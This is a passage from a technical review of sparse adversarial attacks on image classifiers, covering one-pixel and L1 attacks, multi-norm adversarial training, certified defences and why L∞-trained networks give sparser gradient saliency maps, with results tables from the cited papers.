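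*Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) traced the effect of a single changed pixel through a ResNet by comparing the activations for the clean and altered images at each convolutional layer. In a successful attack, the difference grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid, but it could spread just as widely when the attack failed. In one failed attack, the network's confidence in the correct label fell only from 100% to 99%. A large effect inside the network therefore doesn't show that the pixel mattered to the answer.

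They also tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and, for each success, applied the same change to a random pixel and to one of the eight adjacent pixels. The first column of figures gives the share of images on which the original attack succeeded, and the other two give the share of those successes in which the moved change still fooled the classifier.

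| Network | Original attack | Moved to a random pixel | Moved to an adjacent pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 4.9% | 33.1% |
| ResNet | 33% | 3.1% | 31.3% |

Position matters, since changing an adjacent pixel worked seven to ten times as often as changing a random one. But if about a third of adjacent pixels work, a successfully attacked pixel has on average two or three neighbours that would also have worked with the same colour, and perhaps more with other colours. A map that marks only the attacked pixel as important is therefore misleading.

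Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable part of the image is the receptive field, the patch that feeds a given unit in the network. This is plausible, because adjacent pixels feed mostly the same units and the two networks gave similar rates. But Vargas and Su tested only adjacent and random positions. Moving the change by two, five or ten pixels would show how large the vulnerable area is.

Classifiers may also rely on patterns that people don't notice. In *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns that help predict the class but that small changes can reverse. In one experiment, they altered training pictures until a network assigned them to a different class, labelled them with that class and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified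 ordinary photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained something that predicts the class.

If so, a perturbation that looks like noise may show a pattern the classifier uses. The usual visual check of whether the changes fall on the object therefore can't prove whether an attack has found the important features. However, the experiment used dense attacks, so it doesn't show whether the few large changes in a sparse attack exploit the same kind of pattern.

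### Robust classifiers

Many researchers accept these objections for ordinary networks but not for adversarially trained ones. According to *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), attacks on ordinary classifiers produce noise that people can't see, while attacks on robust ones produce changes that people can recognise. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) calls robustness necessary for visual counterfactual explanations.

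In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for the best norm to use with such a classifier. They took a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks and trained it further against L1 and L∞ attacks. For each picture and target class, they searched for the allowed image to which the classifier gave the highest probability of being in that class. The L2 images changed much of the background, and the L1 images turned single pixels into unnatural, extreme colours. As a compromise, they chose p = 1.5, which is at the upper end of the range that Duhme and colleagues later recommended.

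In a user study, 18 machine learning researchers looked at three versions of each of 94 pictures and marked the properties that applied.

| Property | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Changes are subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The L1 version does worst on all three, even with a robust classifier. The budgets may explain part of the gap, since a limit of 400 in L1 may not be equivalent to 50 in L1.5 or 12 in L2. When Boreiko and colleagues changed a picture of a Samoyed towards "Pomeranian", the classifier's confidence in the target reached only 33% with the L1 version, compared with 94% for L1.5 and 99% for L2. A person is unlikely to see the target class in a picture when the classifier gives that class low confidence. On 2,048 pictures with outlined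 objects, the L1 changes were well placed, so their weakness was in what they added.

The study tested whether people found the changes realistic and meaningful, but not whether the classifier relied on the changed regions for its original prediction.

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions*, also used a robust ResNet-50. To speed up the L1 Frank-Wolfe attack on large images, they changed a chosen percentage of the entries with the steepest gradients at each step, instead of just one. To see what the network associates with a class, they moved random noise towards that class. For "jay", both the sparse and the L2 versions added blue and the bird's striped wing pattern.

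For "white shark", the sparse version contained a fin and a black-and-white body, while the L2 version seemed to contain the bars of a diving cage. Boreiko and colleagues found a similar grid when they changed an image of a coral reef towards "white shark", but not when they changed it towards "tiger shark". Many of the white shark training photographs show parts of a cage. Someone who saw only the sparse version would conclude that the network recognises white sharks by their shape, and would miss the cage.

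The L1 limit can't explain this difference in sparsity. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis set it at 35 × 224 × √3, or about 13,600, which is large enough to allow every perturbation within their L2 limit of 35. The sparser pictures must therefore come from the rule that selects which entries to change. The paper's evidence also consists of examples, with no measured test.

Using a robust classifier also changes which model is being explained. Boreiko and colleagues' robust network was 57.5% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and the two may not rely on the same features. Further tests are needed to show that an explanation of the robust network also holds for the ordinary one. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* tries to avoid this problem by making a classifier more robust without changing its weights.

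### Tests of an importance claim

One useful test is to repeat the attack with different random starts, solvers and target classes, and count how often each pixel appears in the perturbation. Across the three solutions for the majority rule, each feature appears twice, which correctly shows that the features are equally important.

You could also repeat the attack, each time forbidding it from changing any pixel it has already used, until it fails. If no change to the remaining pixels can flip the label, the forbidden pixels form a sufficient set. Under the majority rule, forbidding the first two features leaves only the third, which can't change the answer alone. For a neural network, the forbidden pixels would be only a candidate sufficient set, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no successful change exists. But the test would show whether fixing a few dozen pixels is enough to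 stop the attack or whether it can succeed almost anywhere in the picture.

Deletion tests are closer to measuring support, because they remove evidence without adding colours chosen to fool the classifier. Elliott and colleagues used a standard version, turning pixels mid-grey from the highest-rated down and recording how quickly the classifier's response fell. Their penalised perturbations did better on it than ordinary L2 ones, though neither kind came from an attack designed to be sparse. You could test a sparse attack by replacing the pixels it changed with the average of their neighbours. If the score fell no further than it does for random pixels, the attack would have found places where the image is vulnerable to attack but not the evidence for its label. The test would also need to delete pixels in groups as well as singly, since deleting one feature at a time reveals nothing under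 the "at least one" rule.

Random baselines already exist for the attacks. Modas and colleagues changed random entries, and Vargas and Su moved successful changes to random pixels, but neither control measures support. A pixel drawn from anywhere in the picture is also a weak comparison, because Vargas and Su found that successful attacks on ResNet gathered near the centre and failed ones lay further out. Random pixels from the same object, or at the same distance from the centre, would be a fairer baseline.

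Boreiko and colleagues tested a suspected feature on new pictures. Their L1.5 perturbations towards "Granny Smith", a variety of apple, kept adding marks that looked like text. They inspected the 1,300 training pictures for that class and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the photo agency iStockphoto. They then added a copy of the iStockphoto watermark to the test pictures. The table shows how often the classifiers' "Granny Smith" predictions were correct.

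| Classifier | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra data | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The effect also appears in the two ordinary networks, although the perturbations came from the robust one. But it is small in absolute terms. The published percentages fit a test set with 30 Granny Smith pictures. If that is right, the number of other pictures that the ordinary ResNet-50 classified as "Granny Smith" rose from 3 to 22, out of roughly 30,000 if the other classes were the same size. The watermark lowered that network's overall accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, mostly by causing other mistakes. Boreiko and colleagues attribute these to lines in the watermark that resemble objects such as bows and safety pins. A different watermark with similar lines would have been a useful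 control.

The experiment supports the claim that these networks use the watermark as evidence for "Granny Smith", though it is usually not enough by itself. Here the perturbation added a feature that supports a new class. To test whether a feature supported the original label, researchers would have to remove it from pictures that already contain it.

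## Whether robustness to dense attacks extends to sparse ones

Researchers usually train robust classifiers against dense attacks, most often with an L∞ limit. These classifiers learn to keep the same prediction when almost every entry changes slightly, but they may still fail when an attack changes a few entries a lot.

### Two budgets in 3,072 dimensions

For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞ and 12 in L1. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other.

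| Perturbation | Largest single change | L1 size | Within the L∞ budget | Within the L1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 entries change by 8/255 | 0.031 | 96.4 | yes | no |
| 382 entries change by 8/255 | 0.031 | 11.98 | yes | yes |
| 12 entries change by 1 | 1 | 12 | no | yes |

A perturbation that uses the whole L1 budget without exceeding the L∞ budget must change at least 383 entries, whereas the steepest step under the L1 budget changes only about 25. The L∞ set has more than 10^1,447 times the volume of the L1 set, but none of its perturbations changes any entry by a large amount.

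Robustness to every perturbation in the L∞ set guarantees robustness in L1 only up to a size of 8/255, about 1/380 of the L1 budget of 12, because a larger change could fall on a single entry. Conversely, robustness up to an L1 size of 12 guarantees robustness in L∞ only up to 12/3,072, or about 1/255.

Two linear classifiers can be equally robust to L∞ attacks but differ greatly in their robustness to L1 attacks. The first has a weight of 1 on each of the image's 3,072 entries. The second has a weight of 102.4 on 30 entries and 0 on the rest, so its weights also add up to 3,072. Suppose the correct class leads by 96.4 under each. The smallest L∞ change that removes the lead is 96.4 divided by the sum of the weights, which is 8/255 for both classifiers. The smallest L1 change is 96.4 divided by the largest weight, which is 96.4 for the first classifier but only 0.94 for the second. An L∞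 test therefore doesn't show whether a classifier depends on the whole image or on only 30 entries.

### Early tests

Madry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and invited others to attack it within the same limit. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) removed the limit. They computed perturbations on three undefended networks of the same design, then tested the altered digits on the defended one. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 digits, with perturbation sizes averaged over the successful attacks.

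| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

The elastic-net attack fooled the defended network almost every time, using perturbations about a fifth the L1 size of PGD's. This doesn't contradict the network's robustness to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, because the attack's largest changes are far bigger than that. The experiment had no undefended network as a control, so it doesn't show how much the training helped against L1 attacks.

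Raising the L∞ limit in training can't make it cover sparse attacks, because they often change a pixel by more than 0.5. At a limit of 0.5 or above, no classifier could succeed, since the attacker can turn every pixel of every digit the same grey. Sharma and Chen tried every limit from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At 0.3 the network classified 98.2% of ordinary digits and 91.1% of attacked ones correctly. From 0.4 upwards it scored about 11% or less on both, roughly what it would get by giving the same answer every time.

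Modas and colleagues tested SparseFool on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 after L∞ adversarial training. The attack still fooled the network every time, but the median share of pixels it changed rose from 1.27% (13 pixels) on the ordinary network to 2.44% (25 pixels). The time per image fell from 0.69 to 0.30 seconds. Modas and colleagues attribute the speedup to the flatter decision boundaries of adversarially trained networks, which suit SparseFool's linear approximation. If so, SparseFool may also come closer to the smallest perturbation on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, and the increase from 13 to 25 pixels would understate how much the training improved robustness.

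The pixel counts can be explained without Modas's conclusion that L1 perturbations exploit different image features from L∞ ones. Both attacks on the second linear classifier above rely on the same 30 entries, yet the classifier still looks much weaker in L1 than in L∞.

### Published claims of L1 robustness

A few defences seemed to withstand L1 attacks. Kim and colleagues, and Xu and Yang, reported high accuracy under L1 attacks for networks they trained against L∞ attacks. Madaan and colleagues trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, as did Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. In the paper that introduced L1-APGD, Croce and Hein retested all of these defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using L1-AutoAttack with a budget of 12.

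| Defence | Reported accuracy under L1 attack | Retested accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 81.2% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 7.6% |
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 46.5% |

Croce and Hein could not obtain Kim and colleagues' network, so they trained one themselves with the published code. The drops for the first two defences are due more to weaknesses in the original tests than to the strength of L1-APGD, because five older attacks together left 15.1% and 6.9% accuracy on the same two networks. An image counted as broken if any of the five attacks succeeded.

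The retest also included two networks from Engstrom and colleagues, one trained against L2 attacks and the other against L∞ attacks. Their accuracies on unattacked images were similar, at 91.5% and 88.7%. Under L1 attacks with a budget of 12, accuracy fell to 26.9% for the L2-trained network and 4.9% for the L∞-trained one. With a budget of 8, it fell to 44.2% and 16.0%. Robustness to L2 attacks therefore carries over to L1 attacks much better than robustness to L∞ attacks does.

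Training against L1 attacks alone had seemed ineffective. Maini and colleagues trained a network this way, and it was less than 8% accurate against attacks with a budget of 12. Croce and Hein saw a similar failure, in which the network learned to resist only the perturbations used in training. They suspect that older L1 attacks change nearly the same number of entries every time, so training leaves out most of the perturbations the budget allows. L1-APGD varies this number as it runs. A ResNet-18 trained with ten steps of L1-APGD per image was 60.3% accurate under L1-AutoAttack and 87.1% accurate on unaltered images.

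### Training against several norms

A classifier that has to withstand both dense and sparse attacks needs training against both. Its union accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under every attack, regardless of which norm limits the attack. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed two methods that attack each training image separately in L1, L2 and L∞. MAX trains on the result with the highest loss, and AVG trains on all three.

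Maini and colleagues' MSD combines the norms within a single attack. At each iteration, it computes one gradient, tries a step suited to each of the three norms, and keeps the step that raises the loss most.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, drop the L2 attack. Their method, E-AT, attacks each batch of images in either L1 or L∞. Robustness in both of these norms implies some robustness in L2, and for a linear classifier with weights w and lead m the proof is short. If no perturbation within either budget removes the lead, then

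m ≥ ε∞‖w‖₁ and m ≥ ε₁‖w‖∞.

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w has an output of absolute value m at some input. If no L1 perturbation smaller than ε₁ and no L∞ perturbation smaller than ε∞ changes its decision there, then m ≥ ε₁‖w‖∞ and m ≥ ε∞‖w‖₁. Multiplying these inequalities gives m² ≥ ε₁ε∞‖w‖₁‖w‖∞. Since ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞ is at least ‖w‖₂², the L2 distance to the decision boundary, m/‖w‖₂, is at least √(ε₁ε∞). The usual budgets of ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255 give a distance of about 0.61, which exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5. For an arbitrary classifier, they guarantee only about 0.22. Croce and Hein conjecture that neural networks behave approximately like the linear case, because common networks are piecewise linear.

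They tested the methods by fine-tuning for three epochs on CIFAR-10, starting from a ResNet-18 already trained against L∞ attacks. The budgets were 8/255, 0.5 and 12.

| Further training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | |
| AVG | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
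| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

All four methods raised L1 accuracy from 7.7% to between 46% and 49% and lowered L∞ accuracy by three to five percentage points. E-AT did as well in L2 as the methods that train on L2 attacks, which supports the conjecture. After E-AT, only about 2% of the images withstood the L∞ attack but failed under one of the others. Most images that withstood dense changes therefore also withstood sparse ones, which was far from true before the extra training.

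If each pixel can take any colour, an L1 budget covers every change to only a few pixels. A budget of 12 covers every change to four CIFAR-10 pixels (12 colour values), but not every change to five. Zhong and Liu therefore also train networks on images attacked with Sparse-PGD, which limits only the number of changed pixels. In their tests, this made networks more robust to sparse attacks than earlier kinds of adversarial training did.

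### Recent results

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that training an L∞-robust network on L1 examples for a single epoch greatly reduced its L∞ robustness. To limit this loss, their method penalises differences between the network's predictions for the L∞ and L1 versions of images that it still classifies correctly under an L∞ attack. It also adds the useful part of the updates from ordinary training on unaltered images. A ResNet-18 trained this way from scratch reached a union accuracy of 44.6% on CIFAR-10, and existing robust networks fine-tuned this way reached up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

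Jiang and Singh say they concentrate on L1 and L∞ because those two perturbation sets have the largest volumes. But at their CIFAR-10 budgets, the L1 set has a far smaller volume than the L2 or L∞ set. The argument from linear classifiers is a better reason to concentrate on L1 and L∞.

*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty to RAMP meant to reduce correlations between the network's weights. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets, each with an L1 budget of 12.

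| L∞ and L2 budgets | Method | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 and 0.5 | Tramèr and Boneh | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 2/255 and 0.5 | E-AT | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 2/255 and 0.5 | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 2/255 and 0.5 | RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | Tramèr and Boneh | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
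| 8/255 and 1.5 | E-AT | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| 8/255 and 1.5 | RAMP with S2O | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

The norm with the lowest accuracy depends on the budgets. With the smaller budgets, union accuracy equals L1 accuracy, so every image classified correctly under the L1 attack is also classified correctly under the others. With the larger ones, accuracy is lowest under the L2 attack. E-AT does badly there, probably because it never trains on L2 attacks and the budget of 1.5 is well above 0.61, the level up to which a linear classifier would be robust without such training. Progress on this network has been slow. The 2026 result is 3.5 percentage points above Tramèr and Boneh's method at the smaller budgets and 1.9 above it at the larger ones.

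Union accuracy is lower when the classifier has more classes to confuse. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and weights them differently for each image. Its union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.2% and 35.8% for MSD.

Many networks are still trained against attacks in a single norm, and testing them only in that norm overstates their robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public robustness benchmark. On average, a model's accuracy in its worst norm was 23.5 percentage points below its L∞ accuracy. In the individual profiles, models trained against L∞ attacks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

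All these accuracies could fall if someone finds a stronger attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a set limit can succeed. Randomised ablation is a certified defence against sparse changes. It classifies many copies of an image, each with only a small random set of pixels visible, and takes a vote. If each copy keeps 50 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, a change to five pixels affects only the copies that include at least one of them, which is about 22%. The winning label can lose at most that share of the vote, so if it starts with more than 72%, it keeps its majority whatever colours the attacker chooses. In practice the defence estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability. With these settings it can't cover more than 13 pixels, even for a unanimous vote. Keeping fewer pixels would extend the guarantee, but the classifier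 already sees only 5% of the image in each copy and would make more mistakes. Some certificates cover several norms at once, though Croce and Hein note that their method for this works only for small networks and fairly small budgets.

### An apparent conflict over sparse attacks

Duhme and colleagues report that after adversarial training, attacks with p close to 1 had to alter almost the whole image. SparseFool needed to change only 2.44% of the pixels to fool the L∞-trained network it was tested on. The two results are compatible because the training and the measurement differed.

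Duhme and colleagues attacked three quarters of the images in each training batch, drawing p at random between 1 and 2 for each attacked image. They did not train against L∞ attacks. Many of the perturbations were therefore close to L1, and the rest were closer to L2. Robustness to L2 attacks carries over to L1 better than robustness to L∞ attacks does. The result shows what happens when training includes fairly sparse attacks, but not whether robustness to dense attacks extends to sparse ones.

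The 2.44% is the median share of pixels SparseFool had changed when the label flipped. Duhme and colleagues instead counted every pixel with any change, at the budget that cut accuracy to a third. A more robust network needs a larger budget to reach that point, and a larger budget tends to spread over more pixels.

But the L1 budget doesn't force an attack to change nearly every entry. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an entry has room to change by 0.5 on average, while turning it mid-grey takes only 0.25. Pushing every entry to its limit would therefore take twice the budget needed to turn the whole picture grey. Any budget that leaves something to classify is smaller than that grey budget, so an attack could use it all and still leave about half the entries alone. The high counts therefore probably include many small changes that an attack designed to change few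 pixels would have avoided. Running SparseFool or an L0 attack on the same networks would show how many pixels have to change.

Adversarial training also affected where the attacks changed the images. In the example pictures, L1-APGD concentrated its changes on the object more than the Frank-Wolfe attack did against ordinary networks. Duhme and colleagues saw little difference between the two attacks against adversarially trained networks.

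### Insensitive to small changes, vulnerable at a few pixels

A network can be insensitive to small changes everywhere and still depend heavily on a few pixels, as the linear classifier with 30 non-zero weights does. Shirian and colleagues provide some evidence that L∞-trained networks also combine these two properties. They repeated their test of L1 attacks with capped changes, this time on adversarially trained networks, to find the tightest cap that kept 95% of the successes. The table gives their results for L1-APGD, with a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet.

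| Dataset | Network | Trained against | Success without a cap | Tightest cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | no attacks | 96.0% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | L1 | 8.7% | 32/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | all three norms, with MSD | 12.1% | 64/255 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | no attacks | 89.0% | 4/255 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S12, a transformer | L∞ | 20.8% | none |

L∞ training is designed to make a network resist the many small changes that work well on ordinary networks. If the cap is no higher than the limit used in training, every perturbation the attack can make is a kind the network was trained to resist. The L1 attacks that still work should therefore be those that make large changes. On the L∞-trained transformer, even a cap of 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, eliminated more than 5% of L1-APGD's successes, as it did on the CIFAR-10 version of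 that network.

The evidence is limited because both L∞-trained networks have the same design. On ImageNet, L1-APGD fooled the transformer on only about 150 of the 731 pictures, so losing eight successes was enough to fail the 95% test. SLIDE, the older L1 attack, lost no successes on that network with a cap of 4/255, but it had succeeded on only 6% of pictures.

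## Why training against dense attacks gives sparse gradient maps

Training a classifier against dense L∞ attacks concentrates its gradient saliency maps on fewer pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a photograph of a hummingbird. The map from an ordinary ResNet-50 has noise all over the picture, while the maps from L∞-trained versions are much sparser. The training objective has no term for saliency maps, so the sparsity needs an explanation.

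### From an L∞ attack to an L1 penalty

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. As with a linear score, an attacker with a small L∞ limit of ε does the most damage by moving every entry by ε, which to first order raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. Since adversarial training minimises the loss after the attack, it approximately minimises

loss(x, y) + ε‖g‖₁.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) derives this penalty and shows that, for a smooth loss, the approximation error shrinks with ε².

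The penalty applies to g, the gradient of the loss, whereas a saliency map shows the gradient of a class's logit or probability. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so g equals −1/p times the gradient of p and differs from it only in scale and sign. The gradient of a logit can also differ from g in pattern, because p depends on the logits of all the classes.

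A linear example shows why an L1 penalty favours a few large entries. Suppose the average images of two classes differ by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 in three entries, and the classifier's weights must make the two classes' average scores differ by 1. Many sets of weights do this. The table gives the set whose score falls least under each kind of attack, and how far that score can fall per unit of attack budget.

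| Attack used in training | Norm of the weights it penalises | Best weights | Fall under L∞ attack | Fall under L2 attack | Fall under L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | 2.50, 0, 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| L2 | L2 | 1.54, 1.15, 0.38 | 3.08 | 1.96 | 1.54 |
| L1 | L∞ | 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.17 | 1.25 |

An L∞ attacker can exploit every input entry with a nonzero weight, so a classifier trained against it does better by dropping the less informative entries and relying on the most informative one.

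A network can also reduce the L1 norm by shrinking its whole gradient. Halving every entry halves the norm but leaves the map just as sparse. A lower norm is therefore not evidence of sparsity. Measuring sparsity requires a metric that ignores scale, such as the Gini index or the Hoyer measure.

### Linear models and the lasso

For a linear classifier, the penalty is exact. The worst L∞ attack reduces the correct class's lead from m to m − ε‖w‖₁. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula to study how training changes the weights.

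It closely resembles the lasso, a regression method that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compare the two. In regression, an L∞ attack turns each squared error into

(|error| + ε‖w‖₁)².

With an error of 0.5, absolute weights that add up to 2 and an ε of 0.1, the attack raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.49. On data with ten variables from 442 diabetes patients, adversarial training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of each penalty varied. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same solutions, for a suitable λ, if the outputs are positive, the inputs average zero and the weights are small enough.

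Adversarial training and the lasso can also differ. When a model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training typically fits every example exactly for any attack budget below some threshold, while the lasso does so only in the limit as λ goes to zero. In classification, the L1 norm sits inside the loss instead of being added to it. If the loss is zero above a certain lead, an image whose lead stays above that level after the attack adds no penalty.

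Chalasani and colleagues analyse how a single training step changes a feature's weight. They define the feature's strength, a, as its average product with the label, where the label is 1 or −1 and the feature has been shifted so that its two class averages are equal and opposite. If the weight already has the right sign, the expected step away from zero is at most a positive constant times a − ε. With ε = 0.1, the weight of a feature with strength 0.3 can grow, but the weight of one with strength 0.02 shrinks on average. The theorem covers one-layer models with a convex loss, and features that are independent of the others given the label. A weight at exactly zero moves away again in the direction of the sign of a, so a weak feature's weight is likely to stay near zero but not exactly at it.

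They then tested whether deep networks behave similarly. They measured the Gini index of integrated gradients, a saliency method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. For comparison, they trained other models on unaltered data with an L1 penalty on the weights. The table shows the rise in the Gini index and the loss of accuracy relative to ordinary training.

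| Dataset | Model | Gini rise, L∞ training | Accuracy lost | Gini rise, L1 penalty on weights | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | convolutional network | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (tabular) | logistic regression | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
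| Spambase (tabular) | logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

In logistic regression the two methods do about equally well, because the gradient is proportional to the weights. In a deep network the gradient combines the weights of many layers, and it can be dense even if many weights are zero. The results fit the first-order argument, in which adversarial training penalises the gradient directly.

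### Clearer maps need not be sparser

Maps from robust networks also look more like the picture, which is a separate property. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measure it with the alignment

|x·g| / ‖g‖₂,

where g is now the gradient of the predicted class's score. For a linear two-class score with no constant term, this is exactly the L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary, so a more robust classifier has a better-aligned map. Alignment is greatest when the map is proportional to the image itself, and such a map is as dense as the image.

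Etmann and colleagues penalised the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient instead of using L∞ training. They tested 16 penalty strengths on MNIST and seven on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Median alignment increased with median distance to the boundary, though on MNIST it eventually levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, they saw no correlation between distance and alignment across images. They attribute this to the network's nonlinearity, and leave open whether another norm would change the results.

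### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues extend the explanation from linear models to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Their theorem covers problems with two classes. The training objective adds three terms:

- the ordinary loss on unaltered images
- ε times a robustness term, which measures how far an attack within budget ε can move the score in the wrong direction, divided by ε and averaged over the images
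- λ times weight decay, a standard penalty on the squares of the weights.

This objective is a variant of adversarial training. The two are equivalent for certain losses, but not for −log p.

The theorem describes the limit as the numbers of training images and hidden units grow without bound while ε and λ shrink to zero. The ratio λ/ε must approach a positive constant α, and ε must not shrink too fast. One permitted choice is to have as many hidden units as images, n, and to set ε and λ to n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million images. Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all the classifiers that achieve this loss, the limit minimises

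average L1 norm of the gradient + α × complexity,

where complexity is the least weight decay with which a network of this kind, however wide, can represent the classifier. For a linear classifier the sum is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which resembles the elastic-net penalty. If the attacks are L2 instead, the gradient's L2 norm replaces its L1 norm.

In this limit, the penalty matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest loss. With −log p there is no tie, because that loss is strictly convex and the theorem assumes that the data cover the whole input space. In practice, ε does not go to zero, so training balances the penalty against the loss even without a tie. The first-order argument therefore describes ordinary adversarial training more closely. The theorem also doesn't determine how sparse the resulting gradient will be.

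In a two-dimensional example, Lunk and colleagues made the labels in a central square random, so the data didn't determine where the decision boundary should run there. After ordinary training on 1,000 points, the boundary oscillated through the square. L∞ training produced stretches of boundary parallel to the axes, where the score depended on only one of the two inputs. With L2 training, the boundary ran roughly diagonally, so the score depended on both inputs.

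### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lunk and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a range of L∞ budgets, using five random seeds and the same weight decay. For ImageNet, they used existing L∞-trained ResNet-50s. On both datasets, adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradient and increased the share of entries below a fixed threshold. Even a small budget produced these changes, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training.

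Both of those measures would also change if the gradient shrank uniformly. The Hoyer measure, which uniform shrinking doesn't affect, rose with the training budget on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight decay in ordinary training barely changed it. L2 adversarial training affected the gradient's L1 norm and the network's robustness, but the Hoyer value stayed about the same and even fell as the budget grew. This is good evidence that the sparsity comes from the L∞ norm rather than from robustness in general.

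The gradient maps are sparse only relative to those from ordinary training. In two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the Hoyer value was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the variant from the theorem. A map of 3,072 independent, normally distributed random numbers would score about 0.21, so adversarial training raised the maps' unevenness to about that of random noise. Even in the L∞-trained ResNet-50, very few gradient entries were exactly zero, though most were extremely small.

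### Penalising the gradient directly

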